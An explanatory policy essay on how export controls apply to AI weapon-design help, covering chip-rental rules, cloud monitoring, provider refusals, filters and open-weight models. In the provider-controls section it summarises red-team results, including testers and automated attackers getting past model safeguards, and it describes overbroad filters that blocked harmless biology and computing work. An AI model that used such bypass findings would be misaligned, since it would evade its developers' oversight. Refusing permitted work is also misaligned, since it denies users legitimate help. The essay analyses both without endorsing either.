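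Americans at home also lost access along with everybody else, although BIS had no clear power to cut them off. A ban this broad is hard to maintain, and Commerce ended it after 18 days in return for promises and a filter aimed at one kind of request. To last, a control on weapon designs would have to be about as narrow as that filter, and the company would have to operate it instead of the government.

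Shutting off one company's models also leaves other companies' models available. The Law Reform Institute got its answers from models made by four American developers. To stop answers like those, the government would have had to send orders to all four companies, and the orders would not have bound a laboratory in China.

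## Can governments police the computers people rent?

Commerce could not have sent its letter to a laboratory in China, but a Chinese model still needs chips to run on, and American companies design most of the best ones. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Chinese companies then began renting chips in other countries, which was legal because BIS had issued opinions in 2009 and 2014 that the EAR did not cover rented computing.

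Some of these rentals were very large. According to *Remote Access Security Act*, an article by Introl, a company that installs AI hardware, the Chinese firm INF Tech rented 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips through a data centre in Indonesia, and Tencent signed contracts worth $1.2 billion for 15,000 of them through a Japanese provider. Grunewald (2026), in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, estimates that smuggled and remotely accessed chips probably make up almost half of China's AI computing power. That share can't be measured precisely because the trade is partly hidden, but these two rentals alone show why officials wanted to act.

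### The November rule

On 19 November 2026 BIS put an interim final rule into force, which means that companies must obey it while the bureau collects comments, in this case until January. Other officials wrote it. BIS's own press release, Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), credits the Treasury and the National Security Council. ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI.)

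The rule requires a licence to export advanced AI chips when the exporter knows they are going to a data centre that will provide more than 12 million units of computing power to certain companies. These companies have their headquarters or ultimate parent company in Macau or in a country under an American arms embargo, such as China, Russia or Iran. Officials judge applications case by case.

BIS kept the licence on the sale of the chip but made it depend on who will later use the chip remotely. It did not declare that renting out a chip is an export. The law firm Wiley, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), concludes that the rule narrows the bureau's old position on cloud computing without overturning it.

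Suppose a server maker sells 2,000 advanced chips to a data centre in Poland, which will rent them to a company based in Shanghai. The sale now needs a licence, although the rule does not restrict Poland. If the data centre instead buys the chips for Polish customers and switches to the Shanghai company a year later, it needs a licence for the switch. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), another law firm's summary, notes that this requirement applies even to an owner who had no part in the original sale. Data centres that already had such customers have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence.

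BIS expects data centres, chip exporters and foreign chip factories to investigate who their customers are, including who indirectly owns or controls them. The customer's work matters under the rule in only one case, an exemption for commercial recommender systems, the programs that choose what an online shop or social network shows people. A data centre has to know roughly what its tenant is computing only if it relies on this exemption.

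An operator cannot stay below the threshold by spreading a customer across several buildings, because the rule counts "linked" data centres together. Morrison Foerster describes these as sites networked to share resources, balance workloads and copy data as one system. The rule appears not to combine computers rented from several unconnected operators, so a patient customer could probably rent more than the threshold in total. But without fast links between them, those computers are of limited use for training a single large model, because the chips must exchange results constantly.

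The rule also requires licences for shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where officials see a higher risk that buyers will pass the chips on. American companies are exempt if they file monthly reports, according to Stan (2026) in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*.

The market reacted within two weeks. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) cites reports that Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to the four Southeast Asian countries, and that banks put loans for related projects on hold. Data-centre operators with Chinese tenants are reportedly trying to sell their chips. These reports are early and second-hand, and some companies may only be pausing until they understand the rule. Still, the reports suggest that a government can deny computing power on this scale, because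 a handful of firms make the chips and data centres need bank loans.

### Twelve million units

A chip's total processing performance, or TPP, is the number of operations it can do each second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Chips do more operations on shorter numbers, so multiplying by length puts different kinds of work on roughly the same scale. AMD's MI325X does about 1,300 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, which gives it a TPP of about 1,300 × 16 = 20,800. That is just under the limit of 21,000 that U.S. officials set in January 2026 when they allowed some chip sales to China, according to Tom's Hardware's *U.S. posts official H200 and MI325X AI GPU export rules to China*.

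Nvidia's H100, a common data-centre chip, does about 989 trillion such operations, which gives it a rating of roughly 15,800. The threshold of 12,000,000 is therefore equivalent to about 760 H100s, or about 570 chips at the 21,000 limit.

This is low compared with earlier rules. In January 2025 the Biden administration proposed to let ordinary buyers import up to 26,900,000 units a year, which it thought posed no significant security risk, according to Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence “Diffusion” Rulemaking*. That is about 1,700 H100s. The two figures are not strictly comparable, since the Biden figure counted a buyer's annual purchases and the other counts what a data centre provides to companies from embargoed countries.

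A cluster of 760 chips is enough to train a capable model. The Chinese laboratory DeepSeek reported that the final training run of its V3 model, released in December 2024, took about 2.8 million chip-hours on Nvidia's H800, which computes as fast as the H100 but exchanges data more slowly. The same run would take about 3,700 hours, or five months, on 760 chips. Frontier models need far more computing power, so the threshold would hamper a company well before it could train one.

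### What one designer needs

Running a finished model takes much less hardware than training one. The main requirement is enough memory to hold the model's parameters. Kimi K2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot published in 2025, has about a trillion parameters. Compressed to half a byte each, which is common, they take up about 500 gigabytes. A standard server with eight H100s has 640 gigabytes of memory, enough to hold the model and work on one user's task.

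| Rental | Chips | Units of TPP | Compared with the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| One server running a trillion-parameter model | 8 H100s | About 126,000 | 1% |
| The threshold in H100s | About 760 H100s | 12,000,000 | 100% |
| INF Tech's rental | 2,300 Blackwells | At least 48 million | 4 times |
| Tencent's contracts | 15,000 Blackwells | At least 315 million | 26 times |

The last two rows use 21,000 units for each Blackwell chip, which is lower than the real ratings. A newer open-weight model may need two or three servers instead of one, but that would still be about 3% of the threshold.

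The rental is also cheap. In late 2025 an H100 cost between $1.49 and $3.90 an hour in the cloud, according to the Compute Law Blog, so eight of them for 40 hours would have cost roughly $480 to $1,250. Someone with a long project could buy the eight chips for $200,000 to $320,000, by the same blog's figures, which is a lot for a hobbyist but very little for a government with a missile programme.

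An individual's design job falls outside the rule for several other reasons. The rule applies based on where a company is headquartered, so it does not cover a private person who rents a server in her own name. It covers chip exports and transfers between parties abroad, but not chips that stay in American data centres. And the simulators and drawing programs an agent uses run mostly on ordinary processors, which the rule does not cover.

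BIS's stated reasons for the rule include the danger that embargoed countries will use AI for "developing more effective weapons of mass destruction and advanced conventional weapons". But an embargoed country's weapons designers would not need to train their own model. If a missile bureau gave each of 50 engineers an agent, and one server could run five agents at a time, the bureau would need ten servers, about a tenth of the threshold. The old catch-all control on missile projects would still apply to a seller or cloud company that knew whom it was supplying, but nothing about an order that small would alert them.

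BIS could lower the threshold to cover a single server. Data centres would then need licences to serve almost any embargoed-country business with a modest AI product, including many with no connection to weapons. Officials would have to read many more applications, and a weapons designer's application would look like the others.

### A control on weights that never took effect

The November rule also removed 4E091, the only entry on the Commerce Control List written for AI models themselves. The outgoing Biden administration had created the entry in January 2025 through the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, which also sorted countries into three tiers for chip exports. The entry controlled the weights, or trained parameters, of the most advanced models, defined as those that took more than 10^26 operations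 to train, unless the developer had published the weights.

Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply. On 13 May the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it in the meantime, but the text stayed in the regulations for another 18 months. Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026) noted in the summer that the rule had still not been formally removed. A control on model weights was therefore technically still in the regulations when Lutnick wrote to Anthropic in June 2026, but he relied on other provisions.

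Its removal makes little difference to access to controlled designs. The user of a closed model receives only answers, not the weights, and the entry exempted the open-weight models that a user could run on rented chips. The entry would have required a company to get a licence before copying its model to a server in many foreign countries, and it might have discouraged careless handling of the files. The main loss is legal. Without the entry's published definition of a controlled model, BIS has to argue, one company at a time, that a model is something it may control.

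### The bill in the Senate

The Remote Access Security Act, the bill to let BIS regulate remote use, passed the House by 369 votes to 22, according to Introl, but the Senate had not passed it by early December. In November, Patel, Doug and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Nvidia and the World Without Jensen* that they expected this bill or something like it to move forward after Jensen Huang, whom they called the biggest defender of chip sales to China, resigned as Nvidia's chief executive. Huang has since returned, but Nanos and colleagues still list the bill among legislation on the way.

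The bill would help with a gap in the November rule. Nanos and colleagues point out that Chinese companies may still build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad, since chips that never leave the country are not exported. If Congress let BIS license remote use, the data centre's location would no longer matter.

However, the Act would only give BIS the power to regulate, and the bureau would still have to write a rule and choose whom it covers. A rule with the same threshold would miss the same small users. The Act would also probably do little about closed models. It concerns remote access to controlled items, and since November no entry on the control list has described an AI model. The Act would therefore cover a chip in a data centre but might not cover a model running on it.

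### Asking customers who they are

A different approach would make cloud companies identify their customers, as banks do. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that American providers verify the identity of every foreign customer, keep records, and make their foreign resellers do the same. The proposal was based on an order President Trump signed in January 2021 because foreign hackers were renting American servers to attack American targets. It would also have required providers to report foreign customers who trained large AI models that could help with cyberattacks. That part depended on President Biden's 2023 order on AI, which Trump revoked in January 2025. Commerce does not appear to have issued a final rule by early December 2026.

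BIS has required identity checks in a narrower setting. Its January 2026 chip rule, published in the Federal Register, requires Chinese buyers of chips such as the H200 to have "rigorous Know Your Customer" procedures to keep barred parties from using the chips remotely. The November rule's due diligence goes further, but it is also designed for large customers. Neither rule requires a provider to check the passport of someone renting one server for a weekend.

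If governments required this, the checks would catch people on a published list who used their own names and deter some casual users. After a crime, police who found a suspicious design could also trace the rental to a person. The checks would not have flagged someone like Khojayev, a student with a real name and, as far as anyone has reported, nothing in his record to alarm a cloud company.

Determined buyers can also use aliases. In July 2025 the American company Cadence, which sells software for designing chips, admitted 61 export violations and pleaded guilty to exporting without a licence. The US government alleged that one of its customers, the Central South CAD Center, was an alias of China's National University of Defense Technology, which BIS had put on its Entity List. Miller & Chevalier put the combined penalties at $140 million. Cadence sold expensive products to a few large customers,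 and BIS said the company had "reason to know" this customer's real identity. A provider with hundreds of thousands of small accounts would have much less chance of noticing an alias. Lists and identity rules are still useful, because in this case they gave prosecutors a violation they could prove.

The checks would cost little. The payments company Stripe has charged $1.50 to match an identity document with a photograph of its holder, so checking a million customers once would cost about $1.5 million. Providers would spend more on staff to deal with people whose documents fail, look up who owns a company, and protect stored passport images from thieves. Some honest customers would be shut out, and others would move to providers outside the United States, as European banks moved to Brokat's encryption in the 1990s. Providers would lose this second group unless other countries adopted the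 same rule, which would also leave a designer with fewer places to go.

### What the provider can see

Identity checks would be more useful if providers could also tell what their customers were doing. A company that rents out computers normally knows the customer's account, payment method and internet addresses, and how hard the chips are working. This is enough to recognise a large training run, in which thousands of chips work in step for weeks. But the company can learn almost nothing about what a single server running a language model is being used for, because a novelist, a law firm and a rocket designer would produce much the same pattern.

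Many data centre operators know even less, because they rent out only floor space, power and cooling to tenants who bring their own servers. Greenberg Traurig's *Navigating GPU Export Controls and AI Use Restrictions in Data Center Operations* (2025) observes that these operators may have assumed export controls were not a serious concern. The November rule makes that assumption dangerous for operators with large Chinese tenants, but an operator who sees only how much electricity a tenant uses could hardly spot a weapon design.

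Providers could look inside the machines they rent out. Google Cloud offers customers a service that scans their machines' memory for programs that mine cryptocurrency, a common sign that an intruder has taken over an account. Mining software is fairly easy to find because it is the same program each time. A provider could probably use a similar method to recognise the files of a well-known open-weight model, but many thousands of customers run those models for lawful reasons. To find a controlled design, the provider would have to read the customer's questions and the model's answers, and have someone who understood the control lists judge them.

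Customers would object strongly to having their rented computers monitored. Businesses keep trade secrets, medical records and unreleased products on them, and cloud companies sell encryption partly as a promise not to look. Recent chips, including the H100, can also keep data encrypted in use, so that even the machine's owner cannot read it. Governments could ban that feature for small customers, but this would weaken the security of ordinary businesses to find a few weapon designers. Foreign customers rejected a similar tradeoff when Washington asked for spare encryption keys.

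A customer who does not want to set up a server can pay another company to run an open-weight model and send back the answers. This is usually easier and cheaper than renting eight chips. The company receives each question as readable text and can refuse to answer.

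## What can AI companies refuse, and what do open-weight models undo?

The provider of a closed model can refuse requests too, and it has more ways to do so than a hosting company because it also trained the model and decides who may use it. It can refuse even where export law does not apply. In Case A, the citizen who designs a missile part at home has exported nothing, but her provider is still free to refuse her.

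### One model, two levels of access

Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models together illustrate most of the controls a provider can use. The newest pair still share one underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Fable 5.2, the public version, has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos 5.2, which relaxes some of those safeguards.

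The broadest control is a written rule, such as Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, which bans users from designing, modifying or testing weapons, writing targeting software, arming drones or developing systems for delivering weapons. It also bans using the models to get round export controls when acquiring or transferring weapons. The current version took effect on 12 November 2026, according to ConductAtlas, a site that tracks such documents. The bans cover domestic users who would need no licence, although Anthropic can negotiate different terms with government customers.

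The policy does not match the export control lists, however. A satellite launcher is on the US Munitions List, but a foreign customer who asks for help with one is not designing a weapon. Anthropic also tells users to obey the law in their own jurisdiction, which for this customer would not normally include the ITAR. She could follow every rule in the policy and still receive technical data that American law restricts.

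Developers also train models to decline harmful requests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) covers the September versions of the pair. Testers sent harmful requests in 16 policy areas and seven languages, and the model gave harmless responses to 94.67% of them through the programming interface (API). In Anthropic's own app, where the company adds standing instructions, the figure was 99.53%. Reviewers found the model less steady in long conversations, which engineering work nearly always involves. It sometimes helped before it had established what the user wanted, or relaxed a limit it had already set.

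Filters like the one Anthropic added to Fable 5 in June can also stop an exchange as it happens. The company uses them only "in select domains", where they seem to work well. Gray Swan, a testing company, ran an automated attacker against Fable 5.1 with 200 harmful or borderline questions about cyberattacks, and got useful information on two. Trajectory Labs, another tester, sent more than 6,500 requests and never got a working attack from Fable 5.1 alone. In four sessions, its staff did complete a working attack, but a weaker model supplied the critical steps.

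Anthropic's staff also monitor accounts and can warn, slow down, suspend or ban a customer. The company keeps 30 days of data on Fable users, which lets it trace a suspicious request to an account. Some of these records may reach officials under the promises Anthropic made in June.

### What the laboratories test for

In its announcement of Fable 5.2, Anthropic says that the model and its twin designed three working electronic devices from scratch. But the company announces special safeguards only for cybersecurity and biology, not aerospace, and its two verification programmes cover the same fields.

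The testing has the same gap. The September system card has chapters on chemical and biological weapons, AI systems that act against their developers' wishes, and cyberattacks, but its contents list has no section on missiles, guidance systems or other conventional weapons. The overall refusal rate does not show how the model handles requests about these weapons, because it combines all 16 policy areas. Anthropic attributes most of Fable 5.1's shortfall against its previous release to questions about illegal drugs, and smaller parts to disordered eating and targeted violence.

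The card also asks whether a model could automate, or dramatically speed up, the work of top research teams in fields such as energy, robotics, weapons development and AI itself. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.1 could not, because AI had not doubled the pace of the company's own progress for a sustained period and the model was not close to replacing its researchers. Both reasons concern AI research. A model could be mediocre at that and still be useful in aerodynamics, so Anthropic's answer leaves weapons development unexamined.

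Even the part about AI research is disputed. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, rejects the same conclusion about the November models. He cites an estimate by METR, which tests AI models, that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research by a factor of about 1.9.

OpenAI and Google publish similar documents. OpenAI's usage policies of October 2025 ban the development of weapons, including conventional ones, and under Google's guidelines, its Gemini app should not produce guides for building weapons. But the two companies' safety frameworks leave out conventional weapons. OpenAI's framework of April 2025 tracks biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself, with nuclear weapons as a subject for further research. Google's framework of September 2025 covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation,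 AI research and models that resist control. OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 had a similar gap. It included a section on "conventional and unconventional weapons" but described testing only for the unconventional kind.

There are sensible reasons for these priorities. The frameworks deal with catastrophes, and a nerve agent or a pandemic could kill far more people than an amateur's rocket. The EU's code of practice for AI developers, which Anthropic follows, does not single out conventional weapons either. Testing would also be awkward, because judging whether a model's missile design was right would mean comparing it with information that the ITAR restrict, and many of a laboratory's staff are foreign nationals.

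In 2025, Anthropic got round this problem for nuclear weapons by working with the US National Nuclear Security Administration to develop a filter that separates worrying questions from harmless ones. No AI company appears to have announced a similar arrangement for missiles.

The Law Reform Institute got probable technical data from all four developers' models by asking plain questions, which suggests that trained refusals miss a lot when no filter backs them up. The models it tested probably predate Fable 5, so newer ones may do better or worse. Companies' models surely decline a blunt request to design a missile, and companies may well test more than they publish.

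### Three bad options

An article in Just Security argues that export law leaves a provider with a "trilemma". It can try to judge each answer as the model produces it, block whole fields of engineering, or release the model and risk breaking the law.

Judging each answer fails mostly because there are too many requests. Suppose, for illustration, that a provider handles ten million engineering requests a day, and one in 100,000 asks for a controlled design. A good filter might catch 99% of those and wrongly stop 0.5% of the rest. Each day it would block 99 requests for controlled designs and about 50,000 other requests.

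| Each day | Requests | Stopped by the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled design | 100 | 99 |
| Harmless engineering | 9,999,900 | About 50,000 |

The filter would stop about 500 harmless requests for every controlled design it stopped. If checking each blocked request took an hour, the provider would need more than 6,000 specialists working eight-hour days. With a filter that made a tenth as many mistakes, the provider would still need more than 600. Even the specialists could not settle every case, because they would not reliably know who was asking.

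Users can also try to deceive the filter. Research cited in Just Security found that professional testers got past models' defences more than 70% of the time. Anthropic's recent cybersecurity results are far better, but the company has invested heavily in filters for that field. The older figure is probably closer to the truth for missile engineering.

Blocking whole fields would be simpler, but the experience with Fable 5 suggests it would also stop harmless questions. When the model came out in June, its biology filter passed what Mowshowitz, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, called a "sometimes comically" broad range of questions to a weaker model. Two months later, Anthropic cut biology blocks by about 85% but still barred work such as virology and toxicology, according to Constantin (2026) in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*.

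Anthropic's published scores give a fairly clean estimate of how much an overcautious cybersecurity filter lowers a model's performance. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same underlying model, but Fable scored 5.1 points lower on Terminal-Bench, a test of computing tasks. The blogger paddo (2026) points out in *The Cage Is in the Table Now* that the cyber filter caused this loss on tasks that had nothing to do with cyberattacks.

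Nobody appears to have published a comparable figure for engineering, but a block there would probably stop more legitimate work, because the control lists cover so much ordinary engineering. A student's homework on keeping a rocket stable uses the same mathematics as the early design of a missile. A block on the whole subject would deny students even the general principles that the ITAR do not control. The competition teams whose work Simonds used as the basis for his rocket benchmark would lose the tool entirely.

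Vetted access would help established companies more than students. A large aerospace manufacturer already checks its employees' nationality and has lawyers to fill in an application. A launch start-up with a dozen engineers would find both harder, even though its American staff may lawfully receive the same answers. A university could vouch for its students, but people on temporary visas earn about half of the engineering doctorates that American universities award. A programme that satisfied the ITAR would have to exclude most of these students from controlled subjects.

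People who lose access can also switch to another model. If an American provider blocked aerospace questions, a foreign launch firm would switch to a cheap Chinese model such as DeepSeek's, and an American launch firm would have to work out whether it could safely do the same.

That leaves releasing the model and accepting the risk, which is roughly what providers do now. They forbid weapon design in their terms, train the model to decline obvious requests, and put filters only on the fields that worry them most. If the argument about strict liability is right, they may already have committed violations that nobody has noticed. No government appears to have penalised an AI company because its model gave an answer containing controlled information, so the risk has had little effect on them. The risk of penalties could rise quickly after one well-publicised case of a weapon designed with a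 model's help, and a company that had tested only for biology and cyberattacks would have little evidence of relevant precautions to show investigators.

### Publishing a model gives up the controls

Most of these controls run on the provider's servers, so they are not included when people download a model. The developer can attach a licence that forbids weapon design, but cannot detect breaches. Refusals trained into the model do come with the download, but a determined user can remove them with further training.

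A developer cannot fix a published model for everyone either. Poireault (2026) reported in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that every user got the new filter at once when Fable 5 returned on 1 July. If Anthropic had published the model's parameters, people could have kept using the original version. Withdrawing the official download would have delayed new users only until they found another copy.

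The strongest open-weight models now come from Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot, Zhipu and Alibaba, which makes the Qwen series. Western companies, including Meta with its Llama models, Google, OpenAI and France's Mistral, have also published some. An American ban on publishing model weights would therefore remove some models but leave the strongest ones available.

Before publishing its gpt-oss models in August 2025, OpenAI took the unusual precaution of training copies to be as dangerous as possible and testing them, because it assumed that people would tamper with the models. It concluded that the models did not reach its threshold for high risk. It tested only biology and cybersecurity, so the gap in testing for conventional weapons extends to models that nobody can withdraw.

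### How far behind are open models?

Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023. The gap had ranged from four to fourteen months. Because most leading Chinese models are open-weight, this gap is a reasonable but rough guide to the open-weight lag. In October 2025, Epoch had put the lag for open-weight models from all countries at about three months.

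Both figures measure general ability, and the gap may be different in engineering. Gao and colleagues found almost no gap on tasks that agents did by typing commands, but they did not test Fable, which might have restored a lead of several months. The lag is also measured from a closed model's public release. Laboratories have stronger unreleased models, but outsiders cannot use them, so refusals cannot delay access to them.

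The lag could also grow. Chinese developers train on fewer advanced chips, and the November rule on rented computers should make them harder to get. Some developers may stop publishing their best models. Alibaba already keeps some of its largest Qwen models closed.

### What a refusal buys

Suppose a closed model can first design a working part for a listed missile in January, and open-weight models can do the same seven months later. If every closed provider refuses every such request, a foreign programme has to wait until August to get the design from a model. After that, refusals still deny the programme help from the newest closed models, but it can get this design from an open-weight one.

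How much a seven-month delay matters depends on the rest of the programme. If building and testing the missile takes five years, the delay adds about 12% at most, and it adds nothing if the engineers would have spent that time waiting for propellant or a test stand anyway. For printed guns and small drones, the delay is practically zero, because good designs and free autopilots were online long before AI agents could produce either.

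Supporters of refusal reply that even a temporary delay is worth having. A rival whose tools are always seven months old stays behind as long as the best models keep improving. In cybersecurity, a head start lets defenders find and repair flaws before attackers get equally good tools. Anthropic gives this as a reason for its rules on who may use its models to search for software flaws.

The argument is weaker for missiles, because air defences take years to buy. Governments could use the months of delay to restrict the materials and machines that a new design required, but the MTCR's members rarely agree on a new entry to its control list within a year. A single government could act faster under its own law.

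A better argument for refusals is that most people do not try to get around them. Limits on encryption kept working on ordinary users for the same reason, long after PGP was free to download. Someone with a passing interest in a weapon may give up when a chatbot declines. If they keep trying, the provider has their account details and a record of thirty days of their questions.

Engineers in a state missile programme have computers and a strong reason to keep their questions off an American company's servers, so they would probably choose an open-weight model from the start, even if it were several months behind closed models. A closed provider's refusal policy would then delay them only to the extent that the open-weight model was worse, and the provider would have no record of them.

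## Which changes could make the controls work again?

A missile bureau that runs an open-weight model on its own computers does not apply for a licence or ask any company for help, and no amendment to American export law would change that. Reformers have therefore looked for identifiable people and companies that are still involved, such as providers of closed models, American consultants and firms that sell machine tools.

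### A short list of designs

The Law Reform Institute, whose researchers got probable technical data from four developers' models, wants the State Department and BIS to stop treating every controlled subject alike. Under its plan, set out in Just Security, officials would concentrate on the technologies that matter most to security, holding AI companies to strict standards on those and looser ones on ordinary dual-use subjects. With technical help from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, officials would also try to get past the models' safeguards to see what the models produce.

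A short list would make filtering affordable. In the earlier illustration, a provider handled ten million engineering requests a day, and its filter wrongly stopped about 50,000 of them. Suppose only one harmless request in a hundred is close to a subject on the list. If the filter ignored the rest and made mistakes at the same rate, it would wrongly stop about 500 a day, and about 75 specialists could check every blocked request. The real number of mistakes would be higher, because harmless questions close to a dangerous subject are the hardest to sort, but a large company could pay for several times as many reviewers.

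Publishing the list in detail would show people what to ask about. The Institute kept its own test categories secret for that reason. Broad headings would give away little, since the MTCR already publishes what it considers most sensitive. Officials could share the details with companies in confidence.

The Institute also wants officials to consider whether foreign models can produce the same information. BIS does this for hardware. On 13 August 2026 it eased controls on many drones and their components, partly because comparable ones were available worldwide, according to Steptoe's *Critical Updates to Certain US Export Controls for UAVs*. By then, American drone makers had been complaining about foreign competition for roughly a decade. Open-weight models trail closed ones by months, so officials would have to review a list of designs at least twice a year.

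A strict test would also remove a design from the list as soon as an open-weight model could produce it. It would be better to drop only the duty to block then and keep the duty to log, because many people would still ask the American model.

The plan would help most in Case B, where a foreigner uses an American closed model. It would delay some users, and clear standards would make it easier to penalise a careless company. In Case A, export law does not apply to the citizen at home, but the same filter would probably affect her because her provider cannot tell her from a foreigner. The Institute left out the open-weight models of Case C, and the foreign provider in Case D would have no duty to comply.

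The Institute is confident that the two departments can manage all this, and cites their successful adaptation to cryptography. That precedent is less encouraging than it sounds, because officials adapted mainly by no longer trying to keep the technology from spreading, while still getting an early look at new products.

### Rules about helping

CSET argues that much of the necessary law already exists. Soon after GPT-4's release, it pointed to the catch-all controls and especially to the companion rule for "US persons", which include companies as well as people. The rule bars them from supporting work on missiles or weapons of mass destruction without a licence, and "support" includes performing any service that might assist that work.

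This rule applies whatever tools the helper uses. An American who uses a Chinese open-weight model to improve a missile for a listed country needs a licence, even though BIS has no authority over the model. None of the other proposals for regulating AI covers that situation so directly. In December 2022 Congress expanded the law, which had mentioned only military intelligence, to let BIS restrict Americans' support for any foreign "military, security, or intelligence service". In June 2026 Lutnick still cited the narrower military-intelligence rule against Anthropic.

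CSET also argues that these rules raise no problem of prior restraint because they regulate what a person does rather than information. That argument is convincing for an engineer who joins a foreign missile project, but less so for a company that only answers questions, because its conduct consists entirely of words. In 2010, the Supreme Court upheld the ban on giving expert advice to terrorist groups, but it treated the ban as a restriction on speech and rejected the government's argument that only conduct was at issue.

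The harder problem is what the seller knows. BIS expects a seller who notices something abnormal, a "red flag", to resolve the doubt before going ahead. An account that spent three weeks refining one missile part would surely count, but only if somebody at the company was looking. Britain sets a lower bar. Azman's *Owning the Code, Losing Control*, a guide to British law, explains that an exporter may need a licence if it suspects that an AI system's outputs could support a programme for weapons of mass destruction. This covers more cases, but it also gives companies a reason to drop any customer from a country that worries them.

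CSET acknowledges that the rules do not apply to activity that stays inside the United States and involves no foreign person (Case A), or to foreigners abroad who use foreign technology (Case D and most of Case C). In Case B, they apply if the provider knows enough. They are mainly useful for punishing people who knowingly help, though BIS can also cut off a suspicious customer by naming it to the provider.

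### Licensing the model

The government could also license the model itself. It has tried this twice, with the control on model weights that it never enforced and with the letter to Anthropic. *Sovereign by necessity* points out that removing the old entry from the control list left the underlying legal authority intact, so BIS could write a new one. The First Amendment might not prevent this. Mark and Scher (2025) conclude in *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* that whatever protection the amendment gives a model's algorithms or outputs does not rule out regulation, although they see significant constitutional limits on licensing.

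In a 2026 account for SIPRI, Kolja Brockmann explains why such an entry is hard to write. The basic algorithms have so many uses that they would rarely count as "required" for any particular controlled item. Training data usually starts out just as general, but people then select, label and structure it for a purpose, which the finished data set reflects. Arms manufacturers often commission their own data sets, which makes it easier to tell that a model is "specially designed" for a weapon. A model trained on a navy's recordings to recognise submarines would be a fairly clear case, unlike a general-purpose model. Brockmann warns that controls on all widely useful models would seriously disrupt AI development and trade.

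He therefore suggests narrower steps. Governments could say which uses of AI should trigger controls, possibly including fully autonomous weapons, and publish how they interpret terms such as "required". They could add specific sensitive systems, such as facial recognition, to the control lists. International standards now apply military end-use controls to countries under a United Nations arms embargo, and governments could extend these controls to other high-risk buyers.

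Several researchers favour controls on training data. *Mind the Gap* (2024), a paper on military surveillance and targeting, argues that AI systems have no distinctive hardware or software to restrict, and that only what they have learned sets them apart. According to ThinkTankWeekly's *Export Controls on Artificial Intelligence and Uncrewed Aircraft Systems* (2026), a February 2026 RAND report on AI and drones finds that the United States no longer has a technological monopoly and advises regulators to focus on specialised military training data instead of widely available hardware. The report also calls for more money and technical expertise for BIS.

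That is sensible advice for drones that choose their own targets, because good combat data is scarce and has few civilian uses. It would do little about designs, because general models learn engineering from public text, and Simonds used a simulator and no military data to train a small model to design amateur rockets. For designs, the nearest equivalent to military data is an accurate simulator of a controlled engine or airframe, which software controls can already cover.

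The government could also let each country have a different version of the same model. Chicago Policy Review's *America Is Creating Export-Grade Intelligence* (2026) describes the June order as a step towards this. The term "export-grade" recalls the 40-bit encryption of the 1990s, and foreign customers would have the same reason to buy elsewhere as they did then. One danger from that period would be smaller, because a weaker model on a provider's server does not leave weak code in other people's products. But the provider would still have to know which country each user belonged to, which Anthropic could not work out in June.

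In Case B, requiring licenses for models can deny access more completely than any other measure, as those 18 days showed, but it also cuts off millions of harmless users. It reveals little, because officials learn who wants the model but not what for. It does nothing in Case C once a developer has published the weights, and nothing in Case D.

### Inputs that stay scarce

*The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (Sytsma, 2026), a RAND study, gives the best argument for shifting effort from information to physical goods. Once one company has shown that an AI capability is possible, reproducing it gets cheaper every year as hardware and algorithms improve and knowledge spreads, so more groups can afford it. Export controls delay the spread by raising the cost, but they weaken over time even if nobody relaxes them.

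Suppose that reproducing a capability costs $64 million today and that the cost halves every year. A programme willing to pay $1 million can afford it in six years. If a control makes the capability four times as expensive, the programme must wait eight years. The two-year delay would be the same for a programme with half the budget. Now suppose that the weapon also needs $5 million of machine tools, materials and tests, and that this cost does not fall. A group with $1 million could then never build it, however cheap the model becomes.

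Sytsma therefore recommends using the time to build defences and to control the inputs that turn an AI capability into harm, since these may stay scarce after the models are widely available. He also favours enforcement whose cost grows slowly as the number of people to watch increases. Controls on machine tools fit this description well, because an agency that monitors a few dozen manufacturers need not hire more staff each time another thousand people learn to use an AI agent. But the framework is a simplified economic model and does not measure how fast any real capability is spreading.

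For missiles, such controls mean closer attention to high-strength materials, propellants, precision sensors and the best machine tools. The lists already cover much of this. In December 2025 the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement updated entries on lasers, imaging sensors and ceramic composite materials, and removed some temperature sensors that no longer had military significance. Such updates keep the lists credible with the companies that have to obey them.

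It will not help with small drones. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie, the August 2026 rule moved propellers, controllers, chargers and similar parts for military drones into a less strict category because BIS thought they gave no significant military advantage. Officials would have struggled to keep strict control of propellers that hobbyists buy by the dozen.

China is a bigger obstacle. It refines roughly 90% of the world's rare earths and is on course for about 45% of global manufacturing by 2030, according to *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026). Controls on physical inputs will therefore have a major gap unless China adopts them too. China has its own reasons to monitor who buys sensitive goods, as its new rules on drone autopilots show, but it may not refuse the buyers that worry the United States.

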